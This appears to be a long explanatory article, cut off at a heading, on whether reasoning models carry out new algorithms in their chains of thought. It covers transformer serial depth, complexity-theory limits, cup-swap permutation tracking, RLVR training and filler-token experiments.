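# Whether reasoning models run new algorithms in their reasoning chains

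## What a reasoning chain is and what would count as a new algorithm

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before it answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives an example in which a user asks for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. The model first writes down 5 and 5, works out that their product is 25, then writes down 3 and 7 and checks both conditions before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still works this way.

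Almost no one in the field doubts that training models to write such chains improves results, but researchers disagree about how. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what the models do as "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm", he says. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that a well-known negative result came from a quirk of models now obsolete. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the phrase "new algorithm", which people use for at least three different things. Telling these apart requires knowing roughly how the network produces text.

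### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings each position in the text information from earlier positions, and a feedforward step then transforms the result at each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using these probabilities. One pass through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. Because the pick is usually random, the same question can lead to a different chain on each attempt.

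When the network processes a word, it can use intermediate results from earlier words as well as the words themselves. Each layer reads numbers that the network has already computed for the earlier positions at that depth, which the software stores for reuse. These results can only move forward through the text and up through the layers. For example, what layer 30 computed for the tenth word can reach layer 31 at the eleventh word, but never layer 5. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in an ordinary transformer, the written token is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

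This limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, of Google DeepMind, calculated the limit for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest of them, it is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, the limit is 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt gives the network far more to compute in parallel but almost nothing more to compute in sequence. For a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a limit of 21,235, calculated with an automatic counting tool. Both figures are upper bounds on sequential arithmetic operations, and the number of useful reasoning steps that fit into a pass is surely much smaller.

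Some recent designs send the numbers through the same layers more than once within a pass. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that OpenAI uses such looping in part of Astra. Raschka thinks this is very likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the depth of computation in the company's current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the change may be modest. Running the same layers twice, as the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B does with its 22 layers, makes a network deeper, but the depth is still fixed before the model receives the question.

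### Writing as a loop

After the model produces a token, the software appends it to the input text and runs the network again from the bottom layer. A chain of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand passes in sequence, and each pass can build on the tokens from earlier passes. In programming terms, this is a loop in which the stack of layers is the body and the text carries the state from one pass to the next.

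One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while each list inside the network holds thousands of numbers. A model that uses its text as working memory therefore has to write down the information its later steps need.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, built such a loop on purpose. They reasoned that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot spend more computation on a harder sum before it answers. So they trained models to write out the steps of column addition on what they called a scratchpad, where each line contains everything needed to write the next. For 29 + 57, the first line holds both numbers and a carry of 0. On the next line, the model adds 9 and 7 and writes a 6 and a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry, puts an 8 in front of the 6, and sets the carry back to 0.

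The models were trained on sums of up to eight digits, then tested on sums of nine and ten. Models trained to give the sum directly failed completely on these longer problems. For models that used a scratchpad, accuracy on them rose steadily with model size.

### How reasoning models arose

Nye and colleagues needed training to get most of their results, but researchers soon found that a prompt was often enough. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the example shows that two cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included the steps,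 it wrote out steps too and reached the correct answer, 9. The method helped only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains.

Nobody had changed the network between the wrong answer and the right one. It could already work through such a problem, and the examples brought out that ability. Making an existing ability show up more reliably, without adding a new one, is called elicitation. It is the main rival explanation for everything that came afterwards.

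In these early experiments, people supplied the pattern of the steps. Researchers then let models find useful patterns by trial and error. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates this change at OpenAI to mid-2023 and a project called "RLSlow", whose first results convinced the team that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki describes the advance as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". "Unlocking" sounds like elicitation, but one word in an essay is weak evidence for a technical claim.

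OpenAI released o1, the first public product of this work, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with its earlier model GPT-4o on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the chain. OpenAI hid the raw chains from users, so outsiders could learn little about what the training had changed.

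In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The method starts from a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next token of an enormous body of text but not trained in reasoning. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). In RLVR, the model receives a reward only when a checker confirms that its answer is correct. For a mathematics problem the checker compares the final result with the known answer, and for a programming problem it runs tests.

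DeepSeek's version for the model R1-Zero went as follows:

- The model writes 16 attempts at each question.
- The checker scores every attempt for a correct answer and for the required format, and ignores the content of the reasoning.
- The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation.
- Training makes the text of above-average attempts more probable and that of below-average attempts less so.

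If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the format score, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question about how to solve it. The reward can strengthen only what the model already produces now and then. This is the best general reason to suspect that RLVR amounts to elicitation, but it does not prove it, because easier questions may reward the first part of a method, and the model may then sometimes produce the rest.

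During training, R1-Zero's average score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. DeepSeek's researchers had skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model, and they hoped for "novel reasoning capabilities". The scores do not show whether the model developed any. An average of 15.6% could come from a few problems that the base model always solves or from many that it solves occasionally. In the second case, much of the gain might come from solving those same problems more reliably.

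DeepSeek also used its large model to produce smaller ones by distillation, which means training a model to imitate reasoning chains written by a stronger model. Unlike a model trained with RLVR, a distilled model sees complete solutions from outside, including ones it would never have found itself. This matters for the question of new algorithms because, if the distilled model later follows a method that its base model lacked, its teacher may already have used that method.

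### What makes something an algorithm

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, start from the usual definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs, which they trace to Alan Turing and Donald Knuth. For a dispute about reasoning chains, it helps to add that an algorithm keeps some state, has rules for updating that state, and works across a whole family of inputs. In column addition, the state is the current column, the digits written so far and the carry. The update rule is the same at every column, and the family of inputs is all pairs of whole numbers, however long.

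A network may give 86 for 29 + 57 without running an algorithm, because it stored the answer from its training text. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large network could store every answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, too many for storage to be a plausible explanation. Nye and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of memorization. It is one reason a test on numbers longer than those in training is better evidence of an algorithm than a high score on familiar lengths.

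A set of heuristics, rules of thumb that each give part of the answer, is harder to rule out. One rule might be that a sum of numbers ending in 9 and 7 ends in 6. Another might put 29 + 57 somewhere in the eighties. Together they give 86 without any carrying. They work on many inputs the network has never seen, but fail when a carry has to run through several columns. Santa Fe Institute research described in Quanta Magazine found that reasoning models did well on a carefully designed set of visual puzzles by relying on similar surface-level shortcuts.

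A correct answer also doesn't show which algorithm produced it. Eberle and colleagues give the example of finding a route through a network of connected points. Breadth-first search checks every point one step away, then every point two steps away. Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then backs up to try another. Both will find a route, so evidence of which one a model used has to come from the intermediate states, either in the text or inside the model, and from what happens to the result when an experimenter changes them.

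A model can make errors and still be following an algorithm. A clerk who forgets a carry once in fifty sums is still doing column addition. The pattern of mistakes helps show which method is being used, because a clerk who slips at a constant rate per column will do predictably worse on longer sums, while someone who guesses from the look of the numbers will show a different pattern.

### Three meanings of the claim

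The chain may let a fixed network carry out more serial steps of computation than one forward pass allows. Similarly, a shopper who cannot add up forty prices in their head can do it on paper, which gives them room to carry out the method they learned at school.

The trained model may follow a **new procedure**, meaning a method that its starting model does not produce in any feasible number of attempts. By analogy, a person might always have looked up words by leafing through a dictionary from the front. With the same dictionary and the same eyesight, they now open it in the middle, decide which half holds the word, and repeat this with that half.

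**New internal mechanism.** Training may build components inside the network that the starting model lacked. A professional violinist tunes a string by the same steps as a beginner, listening and turning the peg, but years of practice have changed the professional's ear so that it detects deviations the beginner cannot hear.

The chain can supply more serial steps even when neither of the other claims is true. The prompts that Wei and colleagues used did not change the network, so they cannot have built a mechanism, and they brought out a method the model could already produce, but the model still gained extra passes. Extra serial steps alone cannot distinguish a reasoning model from its base model, since a base model also gets additional passes from any text it writes. Training can change how much text the model writes and how well it uses that text.

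A new procedure doesn't require a new mechanism. A network could combine operations it has had since pretraining in an order that the base model never tries. The result can reasonably be called a new algorithm, because most textbook algorithms are also rearrangements of comparison, arithmetic and copying, and few people would deny that they are algorithms in their own right.

The reverse is also possible. Training might build a component that detects a forgotten carry, and the model would still add in columns but make fewer mistakes. This would be very hard to distinguish from elicitation using exam results alone, and only examining the network's internals could settle which had happened.

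The definition of a new procedure depends heavily on what counts as a "feasible number of attempts". Because the software draws tokens at random, a base model has some tiny chance of producing almost any text, so requiring that it never produce a solution would be too strict. Suppose a solution depends on two unusual choices, each of which the base model makes one time in ten. The base model will find it about once in a hundred attempts, and a model that produces it every time has become more reliable. If the solution depends on twelve such choices, the base model will find it about once in a trillion attempts, and it is no longer useful to call this an ability the base model already had. There is no natural line between these cases, so researchers have to choose a number of attempts and defend it. Some of the disagreement between published results comes from that choice.

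### Two other uses of the word

Reports on AI progress often call reasoning training an algorithmic advance. Almost a year after o1's release, the research organisation Epoch AI described the training as "a major algorithmic innovation". It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, its central estimate was around ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. "Algorithmic" here refers to the developers' training method. A better method might give the model new procedures or make old ones dependable, and either could explain a gain in efficiency.

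The other confusion is between running a new algorithm and giving one as an answer, such as a program or a method for a problem that nobody had solved. Writing an algorithm and carrying it out are separate abilities. Nye and colleagues noted in 2021 that large models could write a correct program for a task but fail to predict its output on a given input. On a set of simple programs, a model trained to predict the result directly was right 20% of the time, while one trained to write out each step of the execution was right 41.5% of the time. A mathematician can also discover a new algorithm by an old procedure, trying one known technique after another until something works, and a model that does the same has produced a new algorithm without necessarily having run one.

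## Permutation tracking: what written steps make computable

Of the three meanings, "more serial steps" is the one about which researchers have proved theorems, and a single puzzle is enough to follow most of them. Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. The model receives a list of swaps, each naming two places in the row, and has to give the final order of the cups. For a list of four swaps, a model that writes out its steps could produce this chain:

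- Start: A B C D E
- Swap places 1 and 3: C B A D E
- Swap places 2 and 5: C E A D B
- Swap places 3 and 4: C E D A B
- Swap places 1 and 2: E C D A B

Each line depends only on the line above it and on one swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every possible step for a list of any length. The current order is the state, the table is the update rule, and the family of inputs is all lists of swaps.

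### Why one forward pass is probably not enough

A network that answers immediately has to work out the final order from the list of swaps within its fixed number of layers. Several swaps in a row amount to one reshuffle of the five places, so the network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 such rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

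Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids the rounds. To find the remainder when the sum of a long list of numbers is divided by 7, a network can average over the whole list in one attention step, because the order of the numbers does not matter. The order of cup swaps does matter, but mathematicians still know a shortcut of fixed depth for up to four cups, because the reshuffles of four objects break down into a few layers of simple counting problems. The reshuffles of five objects do not break down this way, and nobody has found another fixed-depth shortcut for them.

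Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this precise. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest path through the circuit does not grow with the input length, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

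A forward pass fits this description. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, outlines the usual proof. The proof replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates for the averages that attention computes, and then joins the circuits together. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is fixed. The proof assumes that the precision of each stored number grows at most with the logarithm of the input length.

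The class NC1 contains TC0 and may be larger. Its circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for the rounds of pairwise combining. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, because constant-depth circuits can turn every other problem in the class into this one. The problem is just as hard when every step is a swap, since any reshuffle of five objects takes at most four swaps. So if a single pass could track the cups for lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

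Most specialists think they differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that in August 2026 it was still unknown whether TC0 differs even from P, the seemingly much broader class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Two results avoid the assumption, but each has a drawback. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the precision is fixed and the network rounds after every addition, one pass can compute only functions in AC0, a class without majority gates. Permutation tracking is provably outside AC0, but so is the much simpler task of telling whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, so this limit has as much to do with counting as with doing things in sequence. Li and colleagues add that at the text lengths in their experiments, ordinary 16-bit numbers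 behave more like the growing precision of the TC0 result.

The other result is a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, who proved that a transformer with L layers fails at a chain of L dependent function applications once the prompt is long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits. No prompt will ever be that long, so the limit as proved has no practical effect.

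### What a given number of steps adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how writing intermediate steps before answering changes what a transformer can compute. Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | Problems a suitable network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
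| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once and changes state at each symbol. The automaton that tracks the cups has 120 states, one for each possible order.

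Merrill and Sabharwal proved that networks with logarithmic chains can solve only problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, a class slightly above TC0. Li and colleagues showed that such chains stay within TC0 itself if the network uses numbers without exponents. In that case, a circuit can try all possible chains in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have written, so writing the tokens in sequence adds no power. If each token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of 10 tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, the number of versions has 302 digits, which is too many for a circuit to try.

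The two lower rows of the table follow from a general theorem that whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps, some transformer can do with t written steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof requires that attention spreads its weight equally over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, that no position attends to itself, and that the layers use a slightly generalised form of normalisation (the rescaling of numbers between operations). Their upper limits hold without these conditions.

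Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem for circuits. If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it with T written steps. The transformer can have fixed precision, but the lists of numbers inside it must grow in proportion to log n to tell n positions apart. The theorem also allows a different transformer for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one for all lengths. Both results imply that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain with one step per swap solves the cup puzzle at every length and a single pass does not.

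### How the network carries out a step

The proofs consist of instructions for setting the weights. If each order is one token and the network has just written the order after 36 swaps, that order is the newest token in the text, so the network already has it as input. An attention step then fetches swap 37. The network calculates from its position how many orders it has written and finds the swap with the matching number. The feedforward step, which contains the 1,200-entry table, produces the next order.

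A Turing machine is harder to imitate because it can overwrite its tape, while a chain only gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to let each token record a change: the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved in and its new state. To recover the symbol now under the machine's head, the network does the following:

1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the current place on the tape.
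2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was at that place.
3. It reads off the symbol written there at that step.

In Li and colleagues' construction, each token in the chain is the output of one gate in a circuit. The position embeddings also encode the next gate's type and which two earlier values it takes as input. Attention fetches those values and the feedforward layer combines them. The circuit's design is therefore stored entirely in the weights, and the chain contains only intermediate values.

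The other constructions also have the procedure in the weights before the network receives the question, so the theorems do not show whether a network can acquire a new procedure.

### How short a chain can be

In the table, the chain for the cups has about n steps. A shorter chain might be enough, but one proportional to log n is too short if TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta point to one systematic study of such minimum lengths, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). It covers simplified networks whose attention steps each look at a single position, and its bounds need no unproved assumption. As *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises them, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, multiplying two numbers and finding a median each take a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. Deciding whether one point can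 reach another in a directed graph without loops takes at least on the order of E log V steps, for E links and V points. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of these minimums.

Attention in real transformers averages over many positions, so it can count. Checking whether the number of 1s is even is a TC0 problem, so an ordinary transformer might do it without a chain. The bounds for simplified networks are best read as a guide to how chain length grows when each step can use only a little of what came before.

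Length alone is not enough either. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that if a model does better on a task than any constant-depth circuit can, no such circuit can write the model's chain, even approximately. The tokens have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input, so a long row of dots would not be enough.

### Small networks trained on the puzzle

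Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers from scratch on lists of permutations of five objects. In the first of three set-ups, the network learned to give only the final order. In the second, it learned to write the order after each permutation and could read what it had written. In the third, a control, it received the same intermediate orders as training targets, one at each position of the input, but could not read them back. The control separates the benefit of reading the written steps from the benefit of having more to learn from.

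Both set-ups without a chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five objects. With a chain, even shallow networks learned the task well, even though an attempt counted as correct only if every token of the chain was right. The results were similar for two other tasks that specialists consider inherently serial: repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and evaluating a logic circuit gate by gate. Shallow networks in the control set-up did well up to moderate lengths at adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which is in TC0.

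He and colleagues measured how many reshuffles a network can follow in a single pass. They used the 60 reshuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Networks that wrote the running result after each reshuffle reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128. Other networks wrote no chain but were trained to predict the correct running result at every position. With two layers, they could follow about the first 8 reshuffles, with four layers about 30, and with eight layers about 110.

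Each doubling of the layers let the network follow nearly four times as many reshuffles. If this trend continued, a network with 64 layers, the depth of some mid-sized language models, could follow several thousand reshuffles in one pass. Nobody has shown that it does continue, but given these figures, a lack of layers is unlikely to be the reason large models fail on short lists.

### One long chain or many short ones

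A model could write many short chains and take a majority vote instead of writing one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a task where a network must decide which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. As with the cups, each step depends on where the last one ended.

One chain of polynomial length is provably enough to solve the task, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. Under this assumption, the vote fails because writing many short chains and counting their votes is itself a computation of constant depth.

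The researchers built graphs from a series of junctions. At each junction, a short path and a long path lead to the next junction, and a third path leads to a dead end. They trained three four-layer networks, each on a different kind of chain. The first kind gave only the shortest route, the second gave a route that might include detours, and the third recorded a full depth-first search, including the wrong turns. All three networks saw the same number of training tokens. On the largest graphs, the network trained on full searches found a valid route every time, compared with 11.16% of the time for the one trained on routes with possible detours and 0.0% for the one trained on shortest routes.

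The last network could not look ahead, so it chose at random at each junction. Its success rate matched the chance of guessing every turn correctly, which is about 1 in 768 for the largest graphs and falls by a factor of four with each additional junction. The number of short chains needed to make up for this low success rate therefore grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

Three open models with about 32 billion parameters, including a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, followed the same trend on smaller graphs. They were near chance without a chain and needed roughly a thousand tokens before their accuracy rose noticeably, partly because they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Beyond a certain chain length, using extra computation for more votes helped more than using it for more steps.

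### Serial depth in ordinary language models

Kurtulush looked for the same effect in three language models not specially trained to reason: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model answered questions from five standard tests, once with a very short output limit and once with up to 2,048 tokens for a chain. The chain raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics tests, and by 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests that mostly measure knowledge.

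Kurtulush then sorted the mathematics problems by the number of steps they appeared to need. For the larger Qwen model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, the results were:

| Apparent number of steps | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% |

The gap also remained when the names and numbers in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, were changed, so memorized answers are not the main explanation.

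We would expect this if the chain supplies serial steps, but the test cannot isolate that cause because a model with a chain also uses far more computation in total, as Kurtulush acknowledges. The number of steps is also a rough estimate, based for MATH on counting equations. The paper labels the mathematics tests with a class from complexity theory, but such classes concern inputs of unlimited length. Some network of fixed depth could solve a test whose problems never need more than eight steps.

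On a programming test, the reasoning chain lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush does not explain the drop, but the model evidently used the extra steps badly.

### Whether training finds the right weights

Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and colleagues, proved that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this does not mean a network can learn them. For one simple task, there is a proof that a network can learn them.

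Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a network with a single, simplified attention layer. The network receives n examples, each a list x of d numbers and a result y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. It has to work out the weights, w. One method for this is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that reduces the error:

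new w = old w − η · (1/n) · Σ (old w · x − y) x

Here η is the step size and the sum is over all the examples. For example, a single weight might have a true value of 8, with an average x² of 1 and η of 0.5. Starting from 0, the guesses are then 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and the error halves each time.

Huang and colleagues proved that without a chain, this network can do no better than one step of gradient descent, which leaves a large error when the number of examples is roughly proportional to the number of weights. With a chain, the network can write down its current guess, read it back and take another step, which lets it recover the weights almost exactly. They also proved that training reaches this solution from a suitable starting point and that the solution works on new data.

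The proof covers only a narrow case in which attention is linear, the chain consists of lists of numbers instead of words, and the training data contains the correct guess after every step. The researchers therefore supplied the algorithm, and the network learned to carry it out. RLVR provides no record of correct steps to copy.

Even when networks are trained on correct steps, their success can depend on how those steps are written. He and colleagues trained networks to write the running result after every second reshuffle, or less often, rather than after each one. Accuracy stayed at chance for all of these intervals. A four-layer network can combine a few reshuffles in one pass, since such networks followed about 30 when they had a training target at every position. Suitable weights must therefore exist, but training did not find them.

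Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked when a network that has learned from short chains will continue correctly on longer ones. They used an idealised model of learning that favours simple solutions. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, chains that reliably extend to any length solve only problems in TC0, the class that a single pass already covers. Under these conditions, a network might learn to track five cups through 30 swaps with no guarantee of tracking them through 300.

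The difficulty is fetching swap 37. Merrill and Sabharwal could set the weights so that the network finds it at any distance, but trained networks tend to lose track of position in lists longer than those they were trained on. Kraus and colleagues give each item its own marker and repeat the marker in the chain, much as a person might number the swaps and tick them off. If the supply of markers grows with the input and the chain records each change of value, networks in the same idealised setting can learn to simulate any Turing machine.

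In practice the remedy helped only up to a point. Kraus and colleagues trained networks with 25 million parameters on lists of up to 30 permutations of five objects. With markers, the networks generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved this notably. Adding markers to the examples in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

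A reasoning model did much worse than the theorems permit, both with and without a chain. He and colleagues described the puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, as rotating an object among 60 orientations. The prompt gave the result of every rotation from every orientation, so the model only had to look up one entry after another. With a full chain, it was right 62% of the time for 4 rotations and 29% for 8. For longer lists, neither it nor any smaller model in the family exceeded 7.5%. Without a chain, none of them exceeded 3% even for 4 rotations, although two-layer networks trained on the puzzle itself could follow 8 reshuffles. Newer models may well do better.

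### What reasoning training can change

The theorems cover every transformer with the stated properties, including both base models and reasoning models. Kurtulush's three models show large gains from chains without any reasoning training, and the small networks of Li and colleagues learned to write chains by imitation alone. The evidence for "more serial steps" is therefore strong, but it concerns chains in general rather than those of reasoning models in particular.

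It also follows that training cannot remove the limit on a single pass. As He and colleagues put it, it can only change what the model writes in its chain.

Mirtaheri and colleagues observed such a change on a small scale. On smaller graphs, the network that had learned routes with detours succeeded in 21.16% of cases. In each round of further training, the researchers let it attempt 500,000 graphs and trained it on the chains that a checker approved. After four rounds it succeeded in 92.02% of cases. Its chains had become longer, and it often went back after a wrong turn, which none of the original training chains had done.

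The network already went back and corrected wrong turns occasionally before the further training. Choosing at random and never going back would have succeeded in about 16.7% of cases, and recovery from wrong turns probably accounts for most of the four or five percentage points the network scored above that. A method that appears in roughly one attempt in twenty can be found well within a feasible number of attempts, so the further training made an existing form of search dependable and, in doing so, gave the network more serial steps.

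## Dots, wrong traces and deleted sentences: whether the text does the work

In the cup puzzle, each line of the chain contains the order needed to work out the next line. Suppose an experimenter stops the model after the line C E A D B, changes that line to A E C D B, and lets the model finish the last two swaps. If the model reads its state from the text, it will end with E A D C B. If it still ends with the correct order, E C D A B, it must have gone back to the list of swaps, so the altered line did not determine its answer.

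Researchers have tested in many ways whether a model uses the text of its reasoning chain. A chain adds serial steps only if its tokens carry results from one pass to the next, and a model follows the procedure written in its chain only if the written steps affect what it does later. Evidence that the text has no effect would weaken the case for both extra serial steps and a new procedure.

### Dots in place of a chain

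Filler tokens are text without content, such as dots or counting, placed before the answer. They give the network more positions to compute in but no intermediate results to read. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a task that a model can solve with dots alone.

The network receives a list of short digit strings, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. It has to output whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. A list of 12 strings has 220 possible groups of three.

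Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. On inputs of 12 three-digit strings, networks that produced a row of dots before answering reached 100% accuracy. Networks that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, even though they went through the training data five times as often.

The dots help because the work can be divided. At one dot, the network can fetch two of the strings and add them, then check in the next layer whether any third string cancels that sum. Twelve strings form only 66 pairs, so the network can process every pair at once, each at its own dot. To check that the dots held useful results, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a trained network to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

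Dots add only parallel computation, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. A network with any polynomial number of dots stays within TC0. Dots can help a network find three matching strings, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot enable it to track five cups through lists of every length.

The network also needed unusual training. Half of its examples contained dots, and the other half contained real chains that listed the sums of all pairs in a fixed order. Networks that saw only dots stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than networks without filler. The researchers also trained networks on chains closer to how a person would work, which add up the first column and go on to the second only if the first gives zero. In eight of nine runs, these networks did not learn to use dots, and in the ninth the network hardly needed them. Each step in such a chain depends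 on an earlier result, which a dot cannot record. Most reasoning in ordinary text has this form, so it gives a network little practice in using filler.

Early tests on deployed models were consistent with this. Pfau and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering immediately. In one set, however, GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on school-level word problems, but showed no clear gain on three other mathematics tasks.

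In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found a clearer effect in newer models. Without a reasoning chain, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems correctly, and 51% when a count from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text and repeats of the question worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, so the gain probably did not come from a hint that the problem needed care.

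When the same model could write a chain, it solved about 91% of the problems. Counting therefore gave it roughly an eighth of the gain from a real chain. Longer filler is unlikely to close the gap, because very long filler often lowered accuracy.

Gemini 3 Pro gained more from filler on questions where each fact is needed to look up the next. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes tests by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the model's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three such lookups. A deep network can do three lookups in a row in one pass, so this gain does not require extra serial steps either.

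Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on three artificial tasks. Many of the models gained from filler, by up to 13 percentage points. The gain depended on which filler they received, and the best filler differed between models, so empty positions alone don't explain the gain. Training the open model Qwen3-235B further, by reinforcement learning or by imitation, produced no lasting benefit from filler.

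These results show that an improvement with a chain isn't enough to prove that the text matters, because part of the improvement may come from the extra positions, whatever the chain says. William Merrill, a co-author of the dots experiment, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". On Greenblatt's problems, though, most of the improvement depended on the model writing its own text.

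### Training on the wrong maze

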